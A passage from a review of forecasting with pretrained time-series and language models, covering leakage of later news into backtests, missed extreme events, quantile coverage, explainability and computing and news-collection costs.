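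This difference makes sense because a reader can tell from news of a strike that output will fall, but usually not how far. As a check, Tan and Parmar's team gave a model events chosen to match what later happened. The error shrank as the share of matching events grew. So the model did respond to the news, but a real forecaster could not choose articles this way.

### When later news gets into the test

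A language model tested on past events may have read about them during training. Liu and Zhou's team checked for this on 120 series of Google searches by dividing the test at June 2024, when Gemini 2.0 Flash's training data end. Gemini had a lower error than TimesFM-2.5 before that date (0.514 against 0.563) but a higher error afterwards (0.594 against 0.573). Someone who tested only on the earlier period would have chosen the wrong model. Tan and colleagues found a larger effect when language models predicted the direction of share prices, with scores 147% better on periods before their training data ended.

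News searches can leak later information too, because articles may have the wrong date or be updated later. Tan and Parmar's team asked 47 specialists to check 500 retrieved events. Without automated fact-checking, 8.6% of the events contained information from after the forecast origin. With two independent checking programs, the share was 1.6%, and most of the remaining cases were off by a single day.

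Even a low leak rate matters when a forecast uses many articles. If a forecast uses 20 events and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.914²⁰, or 83%, without the checks and 28% with them.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of news-based forecasts, uses a stricter rule and dates each article by when a web crawler saved it. The publishers' dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. A saved copy also can't include edits made after it was saved.

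Using only articles dated before the forecast origin does not always keep hindsight out of a forecast. The software that collected events for TimesX finds peaks and other unusual movements in a series, then searches for news that explains them. If it does this for peaks after the forecast origin, it may select an earlier article only because that article turned out to matter. A forecaster at the time would have had to find that article among many others that led to nothing.

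Regressors can cause the same problem. One benchmark for electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, gives models the actual temperature on the day being forecast. Its test period, late 2014, was also in t0-alpha's training data, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the test on late 2024. The model's average error rose from 144 to 380 megawatts, while the seasonal naive forecast's rose from 331 to 615. Because t0-alpha's error rose from 44% to 62% of the naive forecast's, the harder period explains only part of the increase. Both tests used actual temperatures, so real forecasts would probably be worse.

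### Events that nothing signals

If nothing in the data or the news points to an event, none of these models can predict its date. In the simulation study, the break always comes before the forecast origin because no method could forecast a later break.

Even models given relevant data can miss extreme events. To forecast hourly electricity prices in Texas, Macrocosm, a company that develops simulation models, gave the t0 models 21 regressors for demand, renewable output, outages and weather. The models' average error was 38% below that of a forecast repeating the latest full day of prices, but their 80% intervals contained only 74–75% of prices and missed the extreme spikes.

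A model can make such misses and still have a low average error if it forecasts the quiet periods well, as in the Kaggle contest. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that has a good MASE of 0.66 but contains none of the series' distinct spikes.

A model could still give the right probability of a surge, but only if its output includes rare outcomes. For the hypothetical country with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 2% chance of 1,000, all nine of TimesFM-3's quantiles would be zero even if the model were perfect. t0-alpha returns its 90% quantile when a user requests the 99% one, and about 11% of outcomes exceeded that value in tests. The newer t0-beta has 21 quantiles from 1% to 99%, so its 99% quantile could be 1,000 deaths in this example if the model had learned that such a month was possible.

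On the simulated demand series with many zeros, TimesFM-3's quantiles were slightly less accurate than the quantiles of the series' past values. This resembles the result for conflict deaths, where forecasts based on a country's last 12 months were hard to beat. But the simulated months are independent of one another, so past frequencies are an especially good guide.

### Explanation and cost

A component model can show why its forecast changed. In the seat-belt model, the analyst can read off the estimated effect of the law, its interval and the effect of petrol prices. With t0, an analyst can run the forecast with and without a regressor, but the difference has no standard error and may not measure the event's effect. Ebrahim and El-Kotory's team note that when TimesFM-3 forecasts poorly, there is nothing to inspect. Obermeier and colleagues list limited insight into the role of regressors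 as a weakness of pretrained models.

A language model's written explanation is not a reliable substitute. The software that collected news for LEAF also generated explanations of why each event should affect the series, but the specialists agreed with only 17% of them.

Classical methods can take longer to run than pretrained models. On series of 96 months, AutoARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series and AutoETS 0.11 seconds, both on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds using twelve processor threads, or half that on a consumer graphics card. However, TimesFM-3 needs 1.3 gigabytes of memory, and its licence forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 don't have this licence restriction.

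News adds a much larger cost. Prophet needs only a list of event dates, but forecasts that use news require collecting and checking events, which Liu and colleagues put at about $0.70 per series for every three months of data. At that rate, the 145,063 series in the Kaggle contest would cost about $100,000 for each quarter of data.
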